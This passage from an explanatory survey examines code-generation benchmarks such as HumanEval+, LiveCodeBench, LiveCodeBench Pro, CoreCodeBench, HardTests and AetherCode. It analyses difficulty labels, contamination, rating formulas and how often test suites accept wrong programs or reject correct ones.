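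Other figures also suggest that the set-ups differed. With one answer for each of 164 items, a score has to be a multiple of 1/164, but the HumanEval scores of stable-code (30.72%) and deepseek-coder (80.22%) are not. The average fall from HumanEval+ to HumanEvalNext is 19.9 points, or 17.6 without stable-code and CodeQwen1.5, the two models with the lowest scores on HumanEvalNext. So the new benchmark seems considerably harder for models of this kind, even if the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

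The reason it is harder is less clear. Koohestani and colleagues changed the problems, prompts, references and tests together, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed. They also deliberately left some room in the descriptions for models to work out what to do. This may test a useful skill, but it also risks rejecting reasonable programs.

They later had OpenAI's o3-mini revise the items, for a total of $5.28. Two reviewers compared o3-mini's versions with the ones revised by hand and on average slightly preferred o3-mini's. The ten models scored 21.6% on o3-mini's versions, compared with 38.8% on the ones revised by hand, and the researchers take these results as support for the automatic method. But lower scores alone don't show that a benchmark is better, since faulty reference solutions and unclear prompts also lower them. The reviewers did find that some of o3-mini's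 reference solutions made unintended assumptions.

### Code2Bench and property-based testing

Property-based testing checks code against a rule that should hold for every valid input, rather than against known answers for chosen inputs. A tool generates many inputs, including special cases such as empty lists and very large numbers, and checks whether any of them breaks the rule. If one does, the tool can try to simplify it so that the mistake is easier to understand.

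One such rule for `common` is that the output must be in ascending order. Checking this rule would have exposed the error in ChatGPT's program without a reference solution. But a program that always returns an empty list follows the rule, so testers usually need several rules to specify what a function should do.

*CODE2BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single, much stricter rule: the program must give the same output as the reference solution. EvalPlus makes effectively the same comparison and depends on the reference in the same way. The two differ mainly in how they generate inputs and where their items come from.

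The team collected about 1.17 million Python functions from code that developers had added to GitHub projects between May and September 2025, after the tested models' training data ended. This greatly reduces the risk of contamination, although a new commit can still contain old code. Automatic filters removed functions that depend on the rest of their project, are hard to test, or are too simple or too complex. The team then took a varied sample, and GPT-4o removed trivial functions and wrote the prompts from the code and its documentation.

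Zhang and colleagues kept each remaining function only if its roughly 500 generated inputs reached every branch of the reference solution. Of the 479 remaining Python functions without external libraries, 217 passed. The check removes weak tests, but also functions with branches that are hard to reach, so the final set may underrepresent code with complicated error handling.

The benchmark also has 194 Python functions that use libraries and 249 Java functions. A language model labeled each item's difficulty based on features of its code, such as the amount of branching and the algorithms involved. In the set of 217, 30% are easy, 40% medium and 30% hard.

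Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on these 217 items, at 40.1%, although it scored 97% on HumanEval. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that the new benchmark measures generalization instead of memory. That may be part of the explanation, but the functions are also much longer, averaging 20.6 lines compared with 7.3, and the two effects can't be separated in this comparison.

They also counted programs that passed at least 98% of the tests but not all of them. These made up 6.9% of all answers on the 217 items and 8.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Such a program would pass eight inputs drawn at random from the 500 at least 85% of the time.

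Some of these near misses may be correct programs that differ from the reference in a case the prompt leaves unclear. The reference is the original developer's code, so a bug in it becomes the expected answer unless a filter removes the item. But even if all of Claude Sonnet 4's near misses were correct, its score would only rise to about 49%.

### HumanEval+ in 2026

Models have scored 97% or more on HumanEval, which leaves little room for improvement. HumanEval+ leaves somewhat more. Jadhav and colleagues tested five OpenAI models on HumanEval+ with 27 versions of the prompt, which differed in the required output format, the role given to the model and how urgent the request sounded.

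| Model | Plain prompt | Lowest of 27 | Highest of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8% | 91.5% |

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. o3-mini came last with the plain prompt but got the highest score of all with another. Jadhav and colleagues think a required format helps a model that reasons before it answers, but trouble extracting the code from its answers to the plain prompt could produce the same pattern.

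To measure whether a benchmark still separates models, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) divides the gap between the top scores by the standard error of a difference. On Math-500, the gap was 1 point, or 0.3 standard errors. On HumanEval+ with the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 leads GPT-4o-mini by about 16 points, or nearly four standard errors, but leads GPT-4.1-mini by only 2.4 points, or 0.7 standard errors.

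HumanEval+ can therefore still distinguish models whose scores are far apart, but not models that both score around 90%. The study did not include the strongest models of 2026, whose scores are probably even closer together. No model solved more than 150 of the 164 items with any of the prompts. Someone would have to check the failed programs by hand to find out whether the remaining items are difficult or their tests reject correct answers.

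Adding tests also doesn't solve contamination, because the original problems have been public since 2021. According to the notes on the EvalPlus leaderboard, the companies that train the models are responsible for avoiding contamination.

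## LiveCodeBench: difficulty labels from programming contests

HumanEval has no difficulty labels, and its makers had to write every problem by hand. Programming contest sites regularly publish new problems, label them by difficulty and run each submission on hidden tests. Several benchmarks take their problems and difficulty categories from these sites.

### APPS

In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) built an early benchmark of this kind from 10,000 problems on Codeforces, AtCoder, Kattis, Codewars and similar sites. Each site has its own difficulty scale, so they sorted the problems into three levels. For example, they labeled Kattis problems rated below 3 "introductory", those from 3 to 5 "interview", and those above 5 "competition".

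| Level | Meant to suit | All problems | Test set | Solved by GPT-Neo in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Programmers with 1–2 years of experience | 3,639 | 1,000 | 3.9% |
| Interview | Technical job interviews | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0.57% |
| Competition | Advanced school and college contests | 1,361 | 1,000 | 0% |

GPT-Neo, a small open model, did best of the four models tested, solving 56 of the 5,000 test problems. Later scores were much higher. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists 71.1%, 55.0% and 23.3% on the three levels for GPT-4 with a method called CodeChain. Weighted by each level's share of the test set, these average 51.9%, but the survey gives an overall score of 61.5%, which probably comes from a different selection of problems.

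The test problems have 21.2 tests on average, but about a third have only two or three, so a wrong program can pass by chance when the answer is just "YES" or "NO". Hendrycks and colleagues checked the 12 GPT-Neo programs that passed on problems with two tests and found that 8 were wrong. They report that under 1% of wrong programs were accepted, since nearly 900 others failed. That rate is correct, but the model solved so few problems that even a low rate distorts its score. Counting one more false accept among the problems with three tests, at least 9 of its 56 successes were probably wrong.

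### How LiveCodeBench sorts its problems

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems for *LiveCodeBench* from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, and recorded each contest's date. They worried that contest problems would be too hard to show differences between models. GPT-4 had a Codeforces rating of 392, in the bottom 5% of contestants.

They therefore used only AtCoder's beginner contests and the two easiest Codeforces divisions, and left out problems above a maximum rating. They sorted the rest like this:

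| Site | Easy | Medium | Hard | Number of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | Site's own label | Site's own label | Site's own label | 79, 113, 43 |
| AtCoder | Below 200 | 200 to below 400 | 400 to 500 | 99, 91, 77 |
| Codeforces | 800 | Above 800, to 1,000 | Above 1,000, to 1,300 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Total | | | | 182, 206, 123 |

The difficulty levels have roughly equal numbers of problems, but the mix of sites differs between levels. AtCoder supplies 63% of the hard problems and only 44% of the medium ones. A model that is better at LeetCode's style of problem will therefore show a larger drop from medium to hard, even if the labels mean the same thing on both sites, which nobody seems to have checked.

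The published totals are plain averages of the scores on the three difficulty levels. GPT-4o scored 88.3%, 33.2% and 4.2%, for a total of 41.9%. If each problem counted equally, its total would be 45.6%. Weighting the levels equally keeps totals comparable when new problems change the mix of difficulties.

### Where the tests come from

AtCoder publishes its hidden tests, so Jain and colleagues used those. LeetCode doesn't, so the team had GPT-4-Turbo write generators, which are small programs that produce inputs. EvalPlus had asked a model for the inputs themselves. Contests need very large inputs to catch programs that are too slow, and a generator can easily produce a list of 100,000 numbers, which a model could hardly write out.

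LiveCodeBench used two random and four adversarial input generators per problem. For a problem about a list of weights, a random generator draws short, medium and long lists, while an adversarial one might alternate very small and very large weights. LiveCodeBench checked the inputs by running programs known to be correct, and kept at most 100 inputs per problem. For some recent problems, it also added inputs on which LeetCode's grader had failed a submission. The final benchmark averages 17 tests per problem.

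They left out problems that accept several correct answers, which avoids some false rejects but also removes a whole type of problem.

### Scores by level in 2024

These are some of the results on the 349 problems released from September 2023 onwards:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.3% | 33.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (April 2024) | 85.3% | 33.0% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.8% | 16.3% | 3.2% |
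| Llama 3 70B | 60.7% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.8% | 10.8% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 22.9% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The easy problems separated the weaker models from one another, and the medium problems separated the two best models from the rest. Claude 3 Opus was 18 points ahead of Llama 3 on easy problems but only half a point ahead on medium ones. The hard level was almost useless for comparing models at the time, since a score of 4.2% on its 88 problems means fewer than four were solved.

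### What release dates reveal

If a model has seen a benchmark's problems in training, it should do better on problems published before its training data ended than on later ones. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, released in autumn 2023, solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and close to none from September. GPT-4o's score also dropped on LeetCode problems from November 2023, when its training data ended.

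Contamination is a better explanation for such a drop than harder later problems, because GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop on the same problems. The drops were also mostly limited to LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder stayed fairly stable, possibly because the training data contained many more LeetCode solutions.

Jain and colleagues therefore aim to test each model only on problems released after its training data ended. Their main comparisons use a single period starting in September 2023. This avoids the contamination in DeepSeek's models, but GPT-4o's training data covers two months of the period, so some contamination may remain in its scores. Using only new problems also leaves the fewest for the newest models. With 349 problems, I calculate a standard error of about 1.8 points for GPT-4o's total, slightly more than the 1 to 1.5 points that they estimate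 by resampling.

By 2026 this protection had probably stopped working for many models. The sixth release of the problem set ends in April 2025, according to SourcePulse's *LiveCodeBench*, a summary of the project. Models released in 2026 probably have training data from after that date, so few or none of the problems would be newer than their training data.

The scores are also close together now. On 1 September 2026, the top seven models on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard on a page titled "Archived Benchmark", were within 2.3 points of each other. Claude Fable 5.1 was first with 90.5% and Claude Fable 5 was second with 89.8%. DeepSeek had reported 93.5% for its V4 Pro in April, according to There's AI For That's *LiveCodeBench*, but developers' own figures may use different settings or problems.

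Vals AI's total score allows a rough estimate of performance on hard problems. If at least a quarter of the problems are hard, Claude Fable 5.1 solved at least 62% of the hard ones, even if every problem it failed was hard. The best score on hard problems in 2024 was about 5%.

### Ratings as probabilities

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes the hardest problems, which LiveCodeBench had left out. Its 584 problems come from Codeforces, the college contest ICPC, the school olympiad IOI and similar competitions. It excludes LeetCode because problems there are easier and more often contaminated.

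They define the levels by Codeforces ratings. Contestants and problems share one scale, and a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. For a contestant rated r and a problem rated d,

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

A contestant rated 2,000 therefore has a 91% chance of solving a problem rated 1,600, a 9% chance at 2,400 and a 0.3% chance at 3,000. Problems rated up to 2,000 are labelled easy, those up to 3,000 medium and those above 3,000 hard. Every Codeforces problem in the original LiveCodeBench, including those labelled hard there, would be labelled easy under these thresholds.

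The same formula can be used to estimate a model's rating. Suppose a model solves problems rated 1,600 and 2,000 but fails one rated 2,400. The chance of this result is 41% if the model's rating is 2,000, 56% if it is 2,200 and 45% if it is 2,400. The best estimate is about 2,210, the rating at which this result is most likely. Zheng and colleagues also include a prior, an initial guess about the rating that matters less as results accumulate.

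Under their formula, the ratings of models that attempt the same problems depend only on how many each model solves. If the model in the example had failed the easiest problem and solved the other two, its estimated rating would still be 2,210. They write that a model gets a higher rating for solving fewer but harder problems, even if its pass rate is the same, but this is true only when the models attempt different problems.

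Ratings are more useful than the percentage of problems solved for comparing topics whose problems differ in difficulty. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems about "two pointers" (stepping through a list from two positions) and 37% of those about segment trees (a data structure for questions about ranges). The segment-tree problems were harder, with an average rating of 2,629, compared with 1,777 for the two-pointer problems. The model's own estimated rating was higher on segment trees (2,495) than on two pointers (1,923).

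In 2025, o4-mini-high was the best of 20 models, with 83.1% on easy problems, 53.5% on medium ones and a rating of 2,116. All 20 scored 0% on hard problems. The paper gave this result a lot of weight, but a rating of 2,116 implies at most a 0.6% chance of solving any given hard problem. The easy and medium scores are all multiples of 1/71, so each of these levels probably had 71 problems in this comparison, and the standard error of the 53.5% score is about 6 percentage points.

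Ratings have since risen. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a tracker of published scores, lists 2,176 for GPT-5, 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2,887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the formula holds, a model rated 2,887 solves over 99% of easy problems, so the easy level can no longer separate the best models. By the same formula, it has about a 34% chance of solving a problem rated just above 3,000, so the hard level is becoming useful.

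### Problems that are hard for people and easy for models

The formula represents a contestant's skill as a single number, which works less well for models. o4-mini-high's rating fell to about 1,500 on interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge. The formula gives it a 5% chance of solving an interactive problem rated 2,000, but a 95% chance of solving a segment-tree problem with the same rating. Zheng and colleagues found that people's results vary less from topic to topic.

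One reason is that some problems need long pieces of standard code, which models have seen many times and can reproduce quickly. A person has to type and debug that code before the contest ends, which raises the problem's rating. The models did worse on problems with short solutions that depend on an unusual observation. When the researchers compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating, the model had 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic but 25 fewer in its implementation.

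Models' ratings also depend on the type of contest. Ten models had an average rating of 1,456 in Division 3 contests, which mostly require standard techniques, but 1,111 in contests open to everyone. If contest ratings measured difficulty as accurately for models as for people, the two averages should be about the same.

The ratings of o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini also fell sharply in more recent contests. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the organizers may have started choosing problems that are hard for models, to discourage cheating. Contamination of the older problems could produce the same pattern, but Zheng and colleagues collected problems as the contests took place, and most of the models' stated training cut-offs are before the contests. Under either explanation, a problem rated 2,000 from a recent contest may be harder for a model than one with the same rating from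 an older contest.

### A translation set with the same labels

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?*, turned LiveCodeBench's LeetCode problems into a translation benchmark. They started with 381 problems and removed 16 whose tests an earlier study had found incorrect and another 42 that lacked a solution in at least one of six languages. That left 323 problems, each with a solution in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Translating every solution into the other five languages gives 323 × 6 × 5 = 9,690 tasks.

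The solutions are LeetCode users' programs that pass all the tests. Unlike G-TransEval's hand-made translations, they needn't follow each other's structure. Incorrect tests affected 4% of the problems even though thousands of people had taken part in the contests, which is a useful warning.

The labels describe how hard it is to find a solution, but a model translating code is already given one. The labels still predict translation results, as these pass@10 scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B show.

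| Level | Problems | Code size compared with easy | Ten direct translations | Five direct, five with pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 116 | 1 | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Medium | 160 | 1.7–1.9 times | 87.7% | 93.3% |
| Hard | 47 | 3.1–3.9 times | 70.6% | 79.9% |

In the last column, the model wrote half of its translations by first outlining the program in pseudocode, an informal description of the steps, and then working from both the outline and the original. The paper reports larger relative gains on harder problems, with averages over five models of 4.1% on easy problems, 7.4% on medium ones and 13.8% on hard ones. But harder problems also leave more room for improvement. For this model, the share of failures that the combined method removed fell with difficulty, from 56% on easy problems to 45% on medium ones and 32% on hard ones.

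Longer programs probably explain much of the difference between levels. The hard level's 1,410 tasks all come from 47 problems, so its scores are less precise than the number of tasks suggests.

### Setting difficulty by removing code

Contest labels depend on how people perform. Other benchmarks sort items by the knowledge needed to translate them, as in G-TransEval, by experts' estimates of the time required, or by how often models fail. Fu, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead control difficulty when they create the items in *CoreCodeBench*.

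They took 12 Python projects and recorded which functions each test runs. A language model then picked out the central block of a function. They removed that block and kept the item only if some tests then failed. Depending on the item, the model being tested has to restore the block from a description, restore it from the tests, or repair a version with a planted bug.

The makers can make an item harder by removing a longer block of code, or by removing code from several functions that call each other. For example, a function that prints a report might call one that computes an average, which calls one that cleans the data. Removing code from all three gives an item with three functions and a call chain three deep. The benchmark has 1,104 items with one function and 420 with several, including 91 "difficult" items with at least three functions each.

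Average pass rates fell as the removed blocks got longer. For repairs, they were below 25% when the block had more than 30 lines. They also fell as the number of functions rose, but that would happen even if combining functions created no new difficulty, because the model has more chances to make a mistake. The items that give descriptions for several functions have 3.85 functions on average. If a model restores a single function with probability p, and its failures are independent, it should solve about p^3.85 of these items:

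| Model | One function | Several functions | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.2% | 18.4% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.3% | 16.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 57.4% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.7% | 3.8% | 12.0% |

For four of these models, the number of functions alone accounts for most of the drop. This comparison is rough because the two groups contain different functions. GPT-5.2 did much worse than expected, so it may have had a specific problem with the longer items.

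Faulty descriptions could also make items harder. Engineers inspected 360 of the single-function items and found 78.6% of them acceptable, so about one in five had a description that was unclear, wrong or incomplete. An item that combines several single-function items is more likely to contain a fault. To check whether such faults made the items harder, Fu and colleagues looked at the 48 items in the difficult set built entirely from approved ones. The models scored about the same on these as on the full set, where the best model fixed only 36% of the failing tests.

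Repairing several bugs at once seems to be harder than repairing them separately. All nine models failed all ten items with two bugs each. Gemini 3 Pro fixed 79% of the same bugs when they appeared alone, so it should have solved about six of the ten items if its failures were independent.

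## HardTests and AetherCode: judging tests by the programs they catch

Programming contest sites keep the programs people submit, along with the official tests' verdict on each one. Anyone who writes new tests for a contest problem can run these programs on them and count how often the results differ from the official verdicts. This measures false accepts and false rejects directly, which coverage and mutation scores can't do.

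### Precision and recall

A test suite's precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct programs that it accepts. Suppose models write 100 programs for a problem, 60 of them correct, and a suite accepts 57 of the correct programs and 4 of the wrong ones. Its precision is 57/61, or 93%, and its recall is 57/60, or 95%.

Recall is one minus the false-reject rate r. Precision depends on the false-accept rate a, but also on the share p of programs that are correct:

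precision = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a)

In the example, r is 5% and a is 10%. On a harder problem, perhaps only 20 of the 100 programs are correct. A suite with the same error rates then accepts 19 correct programs and 8 wrong ones, so its precision falls to 70% although its recall is still 95%. Comparing the precision of two suites is therefore fair when both are run on the same programs, but not when the programs come from different models or are written for problems of different difficulty.

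Both measures treat the official verdict as the truth. If the official tests missed a mistake, the program counts as correct.

### The warning from CodeContests

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for solving contest problems, wrote many programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, and submitted up to ten of the rest. When a system makes so many attempts, weak tests are likely to let a wrong program through. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) found that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed all the tests in existing collections of programming problems were wrong.

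AlphaCode's own collection, CodeContests, was no better at first, with 62% of the programs its tests accepted being wrong. AlphaCode added tests by mutating the existing inputs, much as EvalPlus did a year later, and filtered the problems. This cut the share of wrong programs to 4%, raising precision from 38% to 96%. AlphaCode's best model solved 34.2% of the held-out problems, a figure that would have meant little with the original tests.

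The 4% doesn't include programs that give the right answers too slowly. *HARDTESTS* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests have the right logic but are too slow for the official tests. Slightly changing a small input produces another small input, on which even a slow program finishes in time.

### How HardTests generates tests

HardTests is also designed to catch slow programs. In one example, a program solves a tree problem in time proportional to the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. A random tree with 100,000 nodes might have a depth of about 30, so the program takes around 3 million steps. If the tree is one long chain, the depth is 100,000 and the program takes billions of steps. Random inputs would almost never include such a chain.

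HardTests has GPT-4o write programs that produce the test inputs, as LiveCodeBench did. The method starts with a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the rules in the problem statement. For example, one problem gives the lengths of several sticks and guarantees that they can't form a polygon. The validator has to check that the longest stick is at least as long as all the others combined.

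GPT-4o then produces three kinds of input:

- **Small inputs.** It writes ten of these directly, imitating the examples in the problem statement.
- **Random inputs.** It writes a generator, which runs 20 times. If the answer is "Yes" for almost every random input, it instead writes one generator for "Yes" inputs and another for "No" inputs, and each runs ten times.
- **Hacking inputs.** It lists plausible but flawed ways to solve the problem and writes a generator aimed at each, such as one that builds long chains. Each runs ten times.

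The validator removes any input that breaks the rules. To find the right outputs, HardTests runs up to eight accepted human-written programs. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the method keeps the inputs on which they agree and drops the others. This prevents some false rejects, but it may also remove useful tests. When two accepted programs disagree on a valid input, one of them probably has a bug that the official tests missed, and other programs may fail on the same input.

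Some problems have several correct answers, such as a list in any order or any choice of directions for a graph's edges that creates no cycles. For 25.4% of the problems, GPT-4o wrote a special checker, which decides whether an answer is acceptable even if it differs from the reference output. The checkers make it possible to include problems of this kind, which LiveCodeBench left out, but an error in a checker can cause false accepts or false rejects on every test for that problem.

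### What the tests caught

He and colleagues compared HardTests with TACO, an earlier collection for which a language model wrote extra inputs directly. Three models wrote ten programs for each of 653 AtCoder and 600 Codeforces problems, and the official tests determined which programs were correct. On average, HardTests had 11.3 points higher precision and 17.5 points higher recall, although the published results for the three models on the two sites average to a recall gain of 17.2 points. *HARDTESTGEN*, the conference version (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026), describes a smaller collection of 26,600 problems, with a similar gain in precision (11.2 points) but a smaller gain in recall (about 11 points).

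The published percentages for the hardest AtCoder problems match these numbers of accepted programs:

| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: correct, of 19 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: wrong | GPT-4o: correct, of 304 | GPT-4o: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 13 | 47 | 216 | 132 |
| HardTests, small inputs only | 18 | 155 | 303 | 362 |
| HardTests, small and random inputs | 18 | 13 | 301 | 80 |
| HardTests, all inputs | 18 | 12 | 298 | 56 |

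Random inputs made by a generator caught most of the wrong programs that the tests detected. The hacking inputs caught another 24 of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only one of Qwen's, and they wrongly rejected three of GPT-4o's correct programs.

HardTests raised precision by 38 points for Qwen and 22 points for GPT-4o. The HardTests paper reports that the advantage is generally larger for weaker models, and attributes this to weaker models tending to write slow programs. Among wrong programs, 30.0% of those written by models and 14.9% of those written by people failed because they ran too slowly. The gain in precision also depends on how many correct programs a model writes. Qwen wrote so few that removing 35 false accepts raised its precision more than removing 76 did for GPT-4o.

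GPT-4o's mistakes were also harder to catch. It wrote fewer wrong programs than Qwen for the same problems, but the full suite accepted 56 of them, compared with 12 of Qwen's. Liu and colleagues had found the same pattern on HumanEval, where the tests missed far more mistakes by GPT-4 than by weaker models.

HardTests did not have higher precision than TACO on programs written by people. On Codeforces, its precision averaged 79.1% over four difficulty levels, compared with 81.5% for TACO. Its recall was higher, at 93.0% compared with 80.8%. (The paper gives average recalls of 74.4% and 64.6%, apparently because it divided the sum of the four levels by five.)

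The choice of tests can also affect training. HardTests trained Qwen3-4B by rewarding programs that passed, once with TACO's tests and once with its own, and evaluated both trained models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems. Pass@10 rose from 56.2% before training to 57.1% with TACO's tests and 64.8% with HardTests. The difference in pass@1 was smaller, 37.0% with TACO's tests and 39.4% with HardTests, and could easily be chance with so few problems.

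### AetherCode's perfect score

*AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter standard, requiring its tests to accept every correct program the team had collected and reject every wrong one. The benchmark has 456 problems from 2024 and 2025, mostly from the college contest ICPC and school olympiads. The team collected more than 30,000 programs written by people, with at least 5 correct and 20 wrong ones per problem.

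They report recall and the share of wrong programs that the tests reject, which is 1 − a. Unlike precision, this share doesn't change just because more of the programs are correct.

Language models first wrote generators and validators, and people checked the validators. Wang and colleagues considered this check important because many CodeContests inputs break their problems' rules, which makes correct programs fail. The generated tests accepted all the correct programs and rejected 89.9% of the wrong ones. Then 67 experts, most with Codeforces ratings above 2,000, wrote tests aimed at the wrong programs that still passed, until all of them failed. The final suites have 47 tests per problem on average.

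A perfect score on these programs is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the experts wrote tests specifically to make them fail. The 89.9% is a better guide to how the suites would handle new programs, but it was measured before the experts improved the suites. AetherCode could have tested the finished suites by hiding some of the wrong programs from the experts and counting how many of those passed.

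Even if the programs were hidden, 20 wrong ones per problem would be a small sample. A suite that accepts 14% of wrong programs would reject all 20 in a random sample about 5% of the time. With only five correct programs, a suite that rejects 45% of correct programs would still have about a 5% chance of accepting all five.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a perfect score may not be enough for problems with fewer than 50 wrong programs. A second team therefore checked the tests for every problem. Each member had at least three ICPC gold medals and two years' experience of setting contest problems. They added missing special cases and wrote new wrong and slow programs to try out the tests. This is a good safeguard because it doesn't depend on which mistakes contestants made, but the paper doesn't report how many of the new programs initially passed the tests.

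Models may also make different mistakes from people. About half of the Claude models' failures on AetherCode were programs that ran too slowly, while for most models 70% to 80% of failures were wrong answers. A test suite that rejects every wrong program from contestants could still accept wrong programs that are typical of a particular model.

Even a few false accepts matter on the hardest problems. In 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini-high had the best overall score, 35.5%, but scored only 3.8% on the "extreme" problems, which no contestant had solved during the contest. The scores at this level are multiples of 1/80, which suggests 20 problems with four attempts each. If so, 3.8% means three successful attempts. A test suite that accepted 4% of wrong programs would produce about three successes even if all 80 programs were wrong.

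### How many tests are enough?

Many wrong submissions contain the same mistake, so a suite can reject most of them by catching a few common errors. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough*, wanted to find a small set of wrong programs that represents the different errors. For each problem they made a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each official test, and entered 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. This is one of their examples, without a duplicate row:

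| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Column 3 is the sum of columns 1 and 2, so the results of tests 1 and 2 determine the result of test 3 for each of these programs. Columns 1, 2 and 4 are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The rank of a table is the largest number of independent columns it has, so this table has rank three.

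As many tests as the rank are always enough to tell all the recorded errors apart, as long as their columns are independent. Every other column is a weighted sum of the chosen ones, with the same weights for every program, so two programs with the same results on the chosen tests have the same results on all the tests. For the same reason, a program that passes all the chosen tests passes every other test in the table, so the chosen tests also catch every recorded error.

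But fewer tests can be enough if the aim is only to catch the errors. Test 3 catches programs A and B, and test 4 catches program C, so these two tests catch all three. They don't distinguish A from B, which doesn't matter for a benchmark that only reports whether a program passes. The rank is therefore an upper limit on the number of tests needed. The smallest set that catches every incorrect program is the set cover that Liu and colleagues approximated for HumanEval+.

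Luo and colleagues conclude that test 3 adds nothing new because tests 1 and 2 determine its result. This is true only for the programs in the table. A new program could fail only test 3, and a benchmark without that test would accept it. Adding this program to the table would raise the rank to four. The rank shows how many tests are enough for known errors, so it isn't a good reason to remove tests from a benchmark that will be used on new models.

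It is more useful for choosing which wrong programs to keep. Luo and colleagues selected as many independent rows from each table as its rank, looking for programs that fail different tests. They had already dropped programs that fail more than 80% of the tests, because almost any suite would catch those. The resulting benchmark, TC-Bench, has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems and is meant for judging methods of generating tests.

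On a sample of 100 problems, tests generated with LiveCodeBench's method caught nearly all of the wrong submissions, but only a little over half of those selected for TC-Bench. On all of TC-Bench, the best result was 63.0%, from HardTests' method with Claude Sonnet 4. With GPT-4o, the model that He and colleagues used, HardTests' method caught 50.6% and LiveCodeBench's caught 57.6%. LiveCodeBench's method was ahead with seven of the eight models in the main comparison.

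These results don't show that HardTests is generally worse. Luo and colleagues kept only programs that had given a wrong answer on the official tests. This excluded programs that had failed for being too slow, which HardTests was partly designed to catch. They also removed easy and repetitive errors, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that 37% of ordinary wrong programs would pass.

### Two estimates from 2026

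Researchers at Meta needed better tests for training models to write faster programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started with 12,275 problems from CodeContests and had a language model write ten input generators for each. They kept an input only if human-written programs produced the same output for it. The new tests reduced the mean false-accept rate from 8.27% to 2.11%, but they sometimes rejected correct programs.

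When a program that passed the old tests fails a new one, the program may be wrong, the new input may break the rules, or the problem may have several correct answers. Chambon and colleagues therefore removed tests on which too many programs crashed or ran out of time, programs whose results contradicted their labels, and problems with few correct programs or many false accepts. Only 2,723 problems remained. They describe this as accepting lower recall in return for cleaner labels. That is reasonable for training, where a smaller set of reliable problems is often better, but dropping problems that are hard to test may also make a benchmark easier. Removing problems with many false accepts also lowers the average for false accepts, so the new tests may not account for all of the improvement.

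*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (April 2026) found few false accepts without such an effort. Language models planted bugs in correct programs, and the researchers kept only the bugs that the existing tests caught. Nine models, including some that had planted bugs, then tried to repair the programs. From the repairs to LiveCodeBench programs, the researchers took 216 that passed the tests but differed from the original code and submitted them to LeetCode's official judge, which rejected only 4 (1.85%). In a separate check of 100 passing repairs, experts found no errors.

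The researchers cite a false-accept rate of 6.5% for newly written programs on LiveCodeBench, from a sample of 101. They suggest that repairs are easier to judge because a model starts with a nearly correct program and usually changes little. The rejected repairs contained a larger share of unnecessary edits than the accepted ones, but four cases are very little evidence.

The figure is also low partly because most of the repairs were correct. The 1.85% is the share of accepted repairs that were wrong, not the share of wrong repairs that the tests accepted. On average, 72% of the nine models' repairs passed the tests. If 1.85% of the passing repairs were wrong and the tests rejected no correct ones, the tests accepted about 4.5% of all wrong repairs. On a hard benchmark where only 10% of the programs are correct, 29% of the programs accepted by tests with the same false-accept rate would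 be wrong.

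## ClassEval-T, TransLibEval and AutoCodeBench: the same items in several languages

Converting a good test suite to another programming language can make it faulty. Two early ways of building a multilingual benchmark started from HumanEval, which exists only in Python.

The team that built the code model CodeGeeX rewrote the problems by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, including the prompts, solutions and tests. Their benchmark, HumanEval-X, has 820 items, including the Python originals.

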